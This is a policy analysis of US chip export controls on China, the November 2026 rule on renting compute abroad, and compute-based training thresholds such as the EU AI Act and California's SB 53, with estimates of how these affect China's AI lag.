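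One forecast can already be roughly checked. In July, scaling01 used Moonshot's own trend to predict that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range starting on 7 November. By 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and slightly before that range began, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, which scored within about a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. However, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on an Artificial Analysis index, and Artificial Analysis's indexes had also put K3 closer to the frontier than Epoch AI's did.

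## What export controls on chips have done

American policy explains part of the gap between Chinese and American models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. China's record since then is weak evidence of what a chip shortage does to a country's AI labs, because we can't observe how Chinese labs would have done if they had kept buying Nvidia's best chips, the US government changed the restrictions almost every year, and each version left the labs some legal way to get computing power.

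### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020, according to McGuire. In practice the ban covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the H100's links to other chips and sold this version in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS extended the ban to such chips in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated slowly enough to stay under the new limit but had fast memory that made it good at inference.

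Other controls target Chinese chip factories. Restrictions on chipmaking machines began under the first Trump administration and expanded under Biden. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, but only when sold separately, so H20 chips sold to China still contained it.

| Date | What Washington did | Main opening it left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred chips like the A100 and H100, and machines for making advanced chips | The H800; renting abroad |
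| October 2023 | Barred the H800 | The H20; renting abroad |
| December 2024 | Barred memory sold separately | Memory mounted on chips; stockpiles |
| January 2025 | Announced licensing for chip sales worldwide | Never enforced |
| April 2025 | Halted H20 sales | Reversed after three months |
| December 2025 | Approved H200 sales | Newer Blackwell chips stayed barred |
| November 2026 | Restricted renting abroad and sales to five more countries | Small clusters; some commercial systems |

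The January 2025 diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled the trained weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The halt to H20 sales was also short-lived, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

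China has also limited imports of American chips. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing was refusing some of them, including the H20. Washington then began licensing the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, but few were shipped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, telling Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports". Kessler has pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so American reluctance doesn't explain the low exports. In August Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that it grants case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed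 each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

The arrangement ended within three months. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company no longer ships these chips to China (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their governments still disagree about chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

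### Chips that Chinese labs rent abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips, which export controls barred them from buying. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A lab in Beijing could therefore train on chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it. By ChinaTalk's count, renting is China's largest single source of compute, at about 1 million H100e.

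A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the limit is

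12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

For Nvidia's B300, the same calculation gives about 220 chips, or three racks. An operator could try to stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers over many sites, but Morrison Foerster says that data centres linked to share work count as one. Replacing a million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 separate sites, each too small for frontier training. A site with 760 H100s would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

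The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption there. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls this the "commercial recommender exception", which suggests that it covers software that picks products and videos for users. An owner who later switches exempt chips to a restricted use would need a licence. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

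If the rule ended all such renting and Chinese labs found no substitute, China's compute would fall from about 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. At the illustrative growth rate of 12 times a year, that adds

ln(2.8 / 1.8) / ln 12 ≈ 0.18 years

to the lag, or about two months. The loss could be larger, because Chinese renting seems to have been growing. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, so the forecast amounts to 10 to 14% of a year's sales at that pace. By ChinaTalk's count, the chips China rents are only about 5% of the world's compute. Some of the lost sales would have gone to other customers in the five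 countries, and Kress expects demand elsewhere to make up for them.

The rule could still change. BIS is taking public comments until January, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Congress is pushing for tighter controls. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators want a say over chip licences and a system for tracking chips after sale, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports.

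### How much computing power the controls cost China

McGuire argues that the controls work, citing Huawei's output, which is a few percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's finding that Chinese companies own a small and falling share of the world's AI compute also supports his argument. Neither fact shows how much compute China would own without the controls, and any estimate of that depends on assumptions about Chinese spending.

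Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. Epoch AI estimates that China has acquired about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If it had kept buying 22%, and the other buyers had shared the rest in their present proportions, the United States would have 62% of the total and 2.8 times as much compute as China, compared with about seven times now. At the illustrative growth rate, the compute gap alone would put China five months behind, compared with nine and a half at present.

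That assumption is generous to China. The old revenue share dates from before ChatGPT and before American companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. McGuire himself reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

The AI Futures Project's estimates for 2025 give a lower figure. They imply that Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much compute as American ones, which corresponds to a lag of about nine months. Without the extra cost that the controls impose, Chinese companies would have bought a quarter as much, and the lag would have been under seven months, a difference of a little over two months.

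This estimate may be too low, because it assumes Chinese companies would have spent no more if they could have bought the best chips. McGuire thinks the lack of chips is the main reason they spend so little. A reasonable range for the direct effect of the controls is therefore two to five months of lag, or a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 in compute. China would probably trail in compute even with free trade in chips.

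### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

Huang and others argue that the controls backfired because a shortage of chips led Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently. Some of DeepSeek's engineering fits this account. Its methods for overlapping communication between chips with computation help most when the links between chips are slow relative to their computing speed, as on the H800, which had slow links because of the 2022 US export rule.

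Other evidence gives less support to the idea that export controls drove efficiency gains. Google's mixture-of-experts design predates the controls. Chinese start-ups are also short of money, so MiniMax and Zhipu would have had to economise even if Nvidia had sold them every chip they asked for. A lab with little money but full access to chips might have found DeepSeek's savings just as fast.

Suppose, though, that the controls did speed up Chinese research, raising a lab's software progress from 3 to 4 times a year. If the lab kept its methods secret, it would slowly close a tenfold compute gap, in about eight years. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan publish much of their work, however. Let American labs adopt each new method six months after the Chinese lab does. Software then improves fourfold a year on both sides, effective compute grows 16-fold, and the follower's advantage is half a year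 of the extra progress:

(4/3)^0.5 ≈ 1.15.

The follower's lag is ln(10 / 1.15) / ln 16 ≈ 0.78 years, or a little over nine months, compared with 11 months if scarcity had no effect. Most of that improvement comes from both sides moving faster, which shortens the lag from any fixed compute gap. After publication, the follower keeps only a 15% edge in efficiency, which is small compared with the 1.6- to 2.5-fold loss of compute that the controls caused.

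On these numbers, scarcity wins back somewhat less than two months for China, which is nearly all the time it lost to the controls on the lower estimate and less than half on the higher one. The assumed increase from 3 to 4 is a guess, and it would be closer to zero if Scott Alexander is right that labs everywhere already look for savings as hard as they can.

American labs also benefit from the methods Chinese labs publish, and they gain more in absolute terms because they have more chips. If scarcity does lead to better algorithms, the export controls have in effect supported some of American labs' research at the expense of Nvidia's sales. That would be less true if Chinese labs kept their efficiency gains to themselves, but American labs can read the papers and run the code, which takes only a little of the skill at saving compute that Liang thinks they lack. Software written for Ascend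 chips does benefit only the labs that use those chips, though it has not yet put them ahead.

### What the controls did for Chinese chipmakers

Huang's claim about chips concerns both demand and supply. The controls clearly raised demand for Chinese chips. A company that can't buy an H100 has a strong reason to try an Ascend, report its faults and write software for it. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips now provide about a third of China's compute.

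Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry even without the controls. It set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be making AI chips but would have found it harder to win customers from Nvidia.

The argument is weaker on supply. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which means that many of the chips Huawei sold as the controls tightened were made in foreign factories. Huawei is now running out of foreign parts, so its output is limited by the supply of Chinese memory and by SMIC's older machines.

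The controls on finished chips and the controls on factories have therefore had opposite effects on Huawei. The ban on the H100 sent it customers, but it couldn't serve most of them because it was also barred from getting the best lithography machines and memory. If Washington had restricted only the chips, Huang's prediction of a strong Chinese rival would have been much more likely to come true.

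### Three million H200s

In the dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip, these arguments applied to a real decision. In December 2025 McGuire estimated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 chips alone, McGuire wrote, would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would give each company 750,000, nearly three times as many as the largest data centre had at the time.

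Later figures support the production half of this estimate. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, with more and faster memory, so three million H200s count as three million H100e. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make less than half that amount even in 2028, so China as a whole would probably make less than three million H100e that year. The extra chips would have more than doubled the 2.8 million H100e that China has from all sources. At the illustrative rate, that would have shortened the lag by about three and a half months.

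The sales half was a scenario, and actual sales fell far short of it. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, so sales of three million would have required thirty companies to buy their full allowance. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, with roughly as much compute as Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

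Supporters of the sales argued that China should stay dependent on American technology. If Chinese labs ran on Nvidia chips, their engineers would keep writing for Nvidia's software, Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from, and American companies would earn the revenue to fund their next designs. Huang told Patel in April that conceding the market "is a disservice to our country". This argument is stronger over ten years than over two. Huawei sells all the chips it can make and is short of memory, so in 2026 the H200 would have taken few sales from it. But labs are slow to change the software they use, and each one that moves its code to Ascend means the next American restriction would hurt China less.

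The plan's main weakness was that it needed Beijing's cooperation. In 2025, McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get better chips. Washington then offered a much better chip, but Beijing still turned away most deliveries and may have been holding out for Blackwell. According to Technopolis News, the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise has a simpler explanation, that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia.

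The United States could not keep China dependent on American chips while China was blocking their import. Washington may also have made those chips less attractive by halting H20 sales to China in April 2025 and then reversing itself three months later. That reversal gave Chinese buyers good reason to keep a domestic supplier.

Beijing's refusals also make the effect of the controls harder to estimate. For part of 2026, Chinese policy kept out chips that American policy allowed. If Beijing would have protected Huawei in the same way without any American ban, some of the shortage that McGuire attributes to the controls resulted from China's own policy. But the refusals began only after years of American restrictions, so Beijing may never have adopted them under free trade.

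### Why the effect may come late

Supporters of the controls respond to DeepSeek's success by arguing that its early models used chips sold before the rules covered them. This is true of V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s and released 14 months after Nvidia lost the legal right to sell those chips to China in October 2023. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory similarly delayed the effect of the December 2024 controls.

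Stockpiles lose their importance quickly, however. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold more than three years ago make up only about (1/2.5)^3 ≈ 6% of all chips sold to date. Chinese labs' lag has stayed within its earlier range, and on some indexes it has shrunk. If old chips were the whole explanation, the lag should have grown in 2025 and 2026.

Rented and smuggled chips replaced the supply that the controls cut off. ChinaTalk's counts of the two add up to about 1.5 million H100e, or 52% of China's compute. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the controls bar from China. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says this training may have happened in data centres abroad. LongCat may be an exception, since Meituan's account suggests that it trained the model without Nvidia chips. But if most leading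 Chinese models did train on Blackwell chips, their quality is weak evidence of how far efficiency can replace the best hardware.

The November 2026 rule is therefore a better test than anything before it. Labs can stockpile chips they buy but not chips they rent, so the delay should be much shorter this time. Labs that lose their rented clusters in February would have to move training to Huawei's chips, where the gap is widest, or use more smuggled ones. The effect would appear first in models released in the second half of 2027. A widening lag would support McGuire's view that chips decide the outcome, and a steady one would be the strongest evidence yet for Huang's, provided Washington enforces the rule for longer than it kept its H20 ban.

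## Training thresholds and other rules based on computing power

Export controls affect who can get chips. Governments also regulate what developers do with them, most often by requiring extra testing and disclosure for any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Both are forms of *compute governance*, the use of chips and computing power to steer AI development. Efficiency gains weaken training rules more than they weaken export controls, because training rules use the size of a run to estimate what the model can do.

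### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that runs one customer's job at a time, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Regulators can count chips and rate their speed, and large clusters are easy to detect, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 MW. Few companies make the chips. TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer chips towards useful projects and enforce rules.

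Detection has worked fairly well. Cottier and Bye estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite photographs of its cooling units, but they had to infer which chips were inside and could not see what the chips were running. Counting chips has worked less well, with Epoch AI's estimate of those smuggled into China ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

The argument also depends on conditions that Sastry and colleagues set out themselves. Compute governance works best when reaching a given ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when large-scale use requires a large data centre. As long as these conditions hold, few developers can afford to train a dangerous model, and regulators can monitor them. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and methods for training across several sites are slowly weakening all three conditions.

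Another condition for training thresholds to work is that dangerous abilities appear in large general models. Pilz and colleagues give AlphaFold, DeepMind's early model for predicting protein shapes, as a counterexample. Training it took only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 from the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

Kimi K3 led some people to doubt that computing power determines a model's ability. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind employee Anika Somaia argued that export controls and the American investment race both depend on that assumption. K3 is weak evidence against it, because Moonshot used several times as much compute for K3 as for K2. A legal threshold has to assume that a nearly leading model needs some fixed, very large number of FLOP, and K3 is better evidence against that.

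### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force |
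| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and for most duties annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |

These rules determine who has to test a model and tell the government about it, but they don't forbid large training runs. If a dangerous model falls below a threshold, people outside the company might not learn of the danger.

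Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do harm on a large scale. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The EU amended the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), but Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and a way to buy time. In November, the Commission used its powers over the largest developers to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

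National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) confirmed in July that the law was in effect. It covers developers once they start training a model above the threshold, according to the law firm Steptoe. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The main threat to the law is the Trump administration's attempt to override state rules, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, criticizes in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which probably makes a federal law overriding state rules less likely.

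### Efficient models and fixed lines

The usual estimate is that Meituan's LongCat took about 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is estimated at 3% below the threshold, and K3 at between one and two times the threshold. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so an outsider can't tell which side of the threshold LongCat or V4-Pro is on.

All three are far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Cunningham puts K3 at about a quarter of that, and concludes that thresholds written around older model designs may become a poorer guide to a model's ability. SB 53 would not treat LongCat as a frontier model because it is below the threshold, even though Meituan's annual revenue is far above the $500 million at which the law classes a frontier developer as large.

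Some American models fall below training thresholds too. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but not OpenAI's GPT-5, which is the better model.

A fixed training threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It has already identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP. Many of the models above these thresholds will be unremarkable by the time they appear, while better models trained more efficiently stay below them.

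Regulators can change a threshold, and SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP today. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a regulator who wants to cover only those runs must raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25 within a year. A regulator who wants to cover every model that can do what a 10^25 FLOP model does today must lower it instead. If the compute needed for an existing ability falls 16-fold a year, the median rate that MIRI measured, the threshold must drop within a year to about 6 × 10^23, one-eightieth of the raised threshold.

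Cunningham mentions an alternative, Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten in training compute when it was released. A rule based on that definition would keep up with the largest runs without new legislation. It would be awkward to comply with, because a developer planning a run can't know how large its rivals' runs will be. It would also still have missed some efficient models that performed near the top.

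A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, a worry that Brookings reports among critics of SB 53. V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just under the EU threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show that DeepSeek stayed under it deliberately. It does show how little a developer might have to change to avoid crossing a threshold.

### What counts as training

Early thresholds were designed for a single large pre-training run. Developers now use a lot of compute on other steps too, and each is difficult to count.

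California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating practice answers, which a lab could class as inference. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, with three quarters of the latter going to generating answers. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold. If the lab counted only the steps that change the model's parameters, it would report 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

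The compute used to generate synthetic data is easier to count, and the preamble to the EU Act includes it in the total. Generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 50 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU threshold. Distillation is harder to account for because the important compute is what went into training the teacher. If a rival company trained the teacher, a rule that counts only the compute used by the student's developer leaves out the teacher's training.

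A developer can also fine-tune a model that somebody else has released, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that some companies don't track exactly how much compute their training used.

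*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on inference, the compute used to run a model after training. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest that it applies more to reasoning than to factual knowledge. A model trained with little compute that reasons for a long time could therefore be much more dangerous at hacking, for example, than its training compute suggests, even if it is less capable in general than a model trained with more.

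### Finding new dangers and containing old ones

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of why a threshold can be useful and still fail to contain anything. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget

b = f_h(i),

where f_h depends on the price of hardware, and the budget produces a model with performance

p = f_a(b),

where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. A legal threshold fixes b. Algorithms keep improving, so the p that goes with that b rises every year. On Moonshot AI's own figures, 10^25 FLOP spent on K3's recipe should be worth about 2.5 × 10^25 spent on K2's, from a year before.

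Better algorithms let the same computing budget produce a more capable model each year (the performance effect) and let a smaller budget produce the same ability (the access effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described both effects for methods that learn from less data. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to spread like any others, from the largest investors to smaller developers. If so, regulators who oversee the largest developers would find a new danger where it first appears, but that oversight couldn't keep the ability from spreading to developers below the threshold.

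This gives governments time to prepare. Developers can warn them about what a new model can do, and defenders can use the strongest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Cybersecurity defenders may have six to seven months, which is how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Once an open-weight model is released, anybody can download it and remove its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. A delay helps there only if people use it to prepare in other ways, such as building up medical defences.

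How well training thresholds work depends on whether the richest developers reach the frontier first. The record mostly supports Pilz and colleagues' view that they do, since labs with large budgets built every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025. But the model trained with the most computing power was often not the best one. GPT-5, for example, outperformed Grok 4 despite using less. A threshold set near the largest training runs can therefore miss the best model. The EU's lower threshold would have covered both GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it would also have covered many models that pose little risk.

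### Chips, memory and chipmaking machines

Export controls apply to a country's total stock of chips, as would an international register of AI chips, one of the mechanisms Sastry and colleagues describe. If both sides have the same methods, more efficient algorithms don't make limits on chips less effective at preserving a lead.

The limit does much less to contain a particular ability. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from their experiments that restricting hardware can slow progress but can't prevent the gains that come from better algorithms. Even a country whose chip stock never grew would make up for a tenfold shortfall in about five years through such gains, by Patel and Han's figures.

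The main objection is that buyers smuggle chips to get around the limit, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out. A register would have the same weakness, because smugglers wouldn't register their chips.

Limits on memory and chipmaking machines take effect earlier, before the chips are made. McGuire and other supporters of export controls favour these limits, and Sastry and colleagues explain why they might keep working. ASML's most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country can't replace them quickly. Software can reduce memory use, as DeepSeek's smaller cache does, and Huawei has designed a chip around slower memory, but neither makes it possible to print finer circuits.

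Export controls take years to have their full effect because buyers stockpile. They also need the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to cooperate, and they give the restricted country a strong reason to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues list this decoupling among the risks of compute governance. Decoupling would leave Washington with less influence over Chinese AI in the 2030s than it has today, even if the controls worked well until then.

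### Experiments and inference

Epoch AI found that final training runs use a minority of research compute, so a rule about final runs does not cover most of the work that makes them efficient. Sanderson and colleagues argue that oversight should include ways to anticipate algorithmic research and perhaps to guide it. Governments would struggle to do this through rules on compute, because a lab's experiments are thousands of jobs of every size, and many of the innovations that Barnett traced needed only a few chips. A cap on a lab's total research compute is more practical, since it would slow the testing of ideas at scale without requiring anyone to inspect each job. It would also slow harmless research and safety research.

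Inference looks more promising as a point of control if efficiency keeps rising. Someone with a stolen or downloaded model can run a few copies on a few dozen chips, but running a million copies still takes a large data centre, which regulators can find. *Beyond Training* examines ways to govern inference and lists enforcement as an unsolved problem. Data centres run ordinary and dangerous work on the same chips, so telling them apart requires looking at what customers are doing, which reduces their privacy.

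Sastry and colleagues describe a way to separate running a model from training one without reading anyone's data. Chip makers could build chips that exchange data at full speed only within a small approved group. K3 needs at least 64 linked accelerators to run well. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 64 of them would need about 12 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so a limit of 64 would let companies serve K3 but not train it.

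Gains in efficiency weaken this protection, as they do any other protection based on a number. After two years, the 12 years would shrink to 17 months if the compute needed for K3's abilities fell threefold a year, and to 18 days if it fell 16-fold a year. Developers may also learn to train across many small groups of chips with little communication between them, which is easiest in reinforcement learning because chips exchange updates less often. The limit would still be useful against the largest runs, which need thousands of chips to work together.

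### Cloud customers

Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so cloud companies could check who their customers are and report unusually large jobs. Sastry and colleagues suggest both, and add that a provider could make access conditional, for example on an independent audit of the model. A provider can also cut off access the day a customer breaks the rules, which an exporter can't do with chips it has already sold. Sastry and colleagues would not leave cloud companies to decide who gets access, because the companies earn more by accepting everyone.

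The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies sets a limit of about 760 H100s per site. Today a site at that limit would need more than a year to train a model like LongCat. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold in a year, training would take about four months, and if it fell 16-fold, it would take 24 days. To keep covering the same ability, Washington would have to lower the limit repeatedly, until it applied to ordinary businesses.

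Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. As companies use more compute, a fixed reporting threshold covers a sizeable part of the industry, and the reports collect trade secrets in one place, where spies can look for them. A customer can also split a job among several providers, which goes undetected unless the providers share information with each other.

### Outputs and weights

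Restrictions on models themselves become more important as training gets cheaper, because people can use a released model's abilities without training a model themselves. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, cannot be undone. Meituan released LongCat under a licence that allows almost any use, and no later rule can recall the copies already made.

The heads of American labs have lobbied Washington against open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that they would have little reason to do so unless they saw a serious competitive threat. Mozilla supports open-source AI and has a stake in the debate, but his argument is hard to dismiss because Kimi K3 sells for much less than the models it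 competes with. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, GenAI Assembling reported.

An American ban on open weights would not apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek. It could stop American companies from hosting the two developers' models, but anyone with enough chips could still run a copy. A restriction on weights can work for an ability that only a few cooperating developers have, until someone outside the group matches them.

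Limits on model outputs have a narrower aim, which is to prevent distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute followers need several-fold, which suggests that an effective limit would add some months to their lag. But labs would have to enforce it against customers who hide behind thousands of accounts, and followers can now distill from strong open models instead. Neither measure needs a threshold, and both would still have some effect even if regulators could infer nothing about a model's ability from its training compute.

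### Rules on developers

A law can attach duties to a company instead of a training run. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test, but most of its duties also require a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a rich company with efficient models can avoid them. A law with only a revenue test would cover every model OpenAI or Google built, including unreleased models and models trained on other models' outputs, and neither company could avoid it by training more efficiently.

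A test based on revenue is weakest for small companies with strong models. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released K3, according to The Decoder. A test based on research spending would catch more of these companies. Based on Denain and Wu's figures for research compute, a $100 million threshold would cover MiniMax and Zhipu as well as OpenAI, but a start-up with a narrow biology model would still fall outside it. ZwillGen notes that lawmakers acknowledged the risk from smaller systems in SB 53 itself and recommended further legislation.

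Brookings notes that companies might also restructure to stay under a financial threshold. SB 53 makes this harder by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which Steptoe thinks could include major investors.

Training thresholds, like other rules on developers, rely heavily on what the developers report. Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute use and test results. Earlier, California's SB 1047 originally required third-party audits, but its successor, SB 53, does not. Wiener predicts that the audit requirement could return under the state's next governor.
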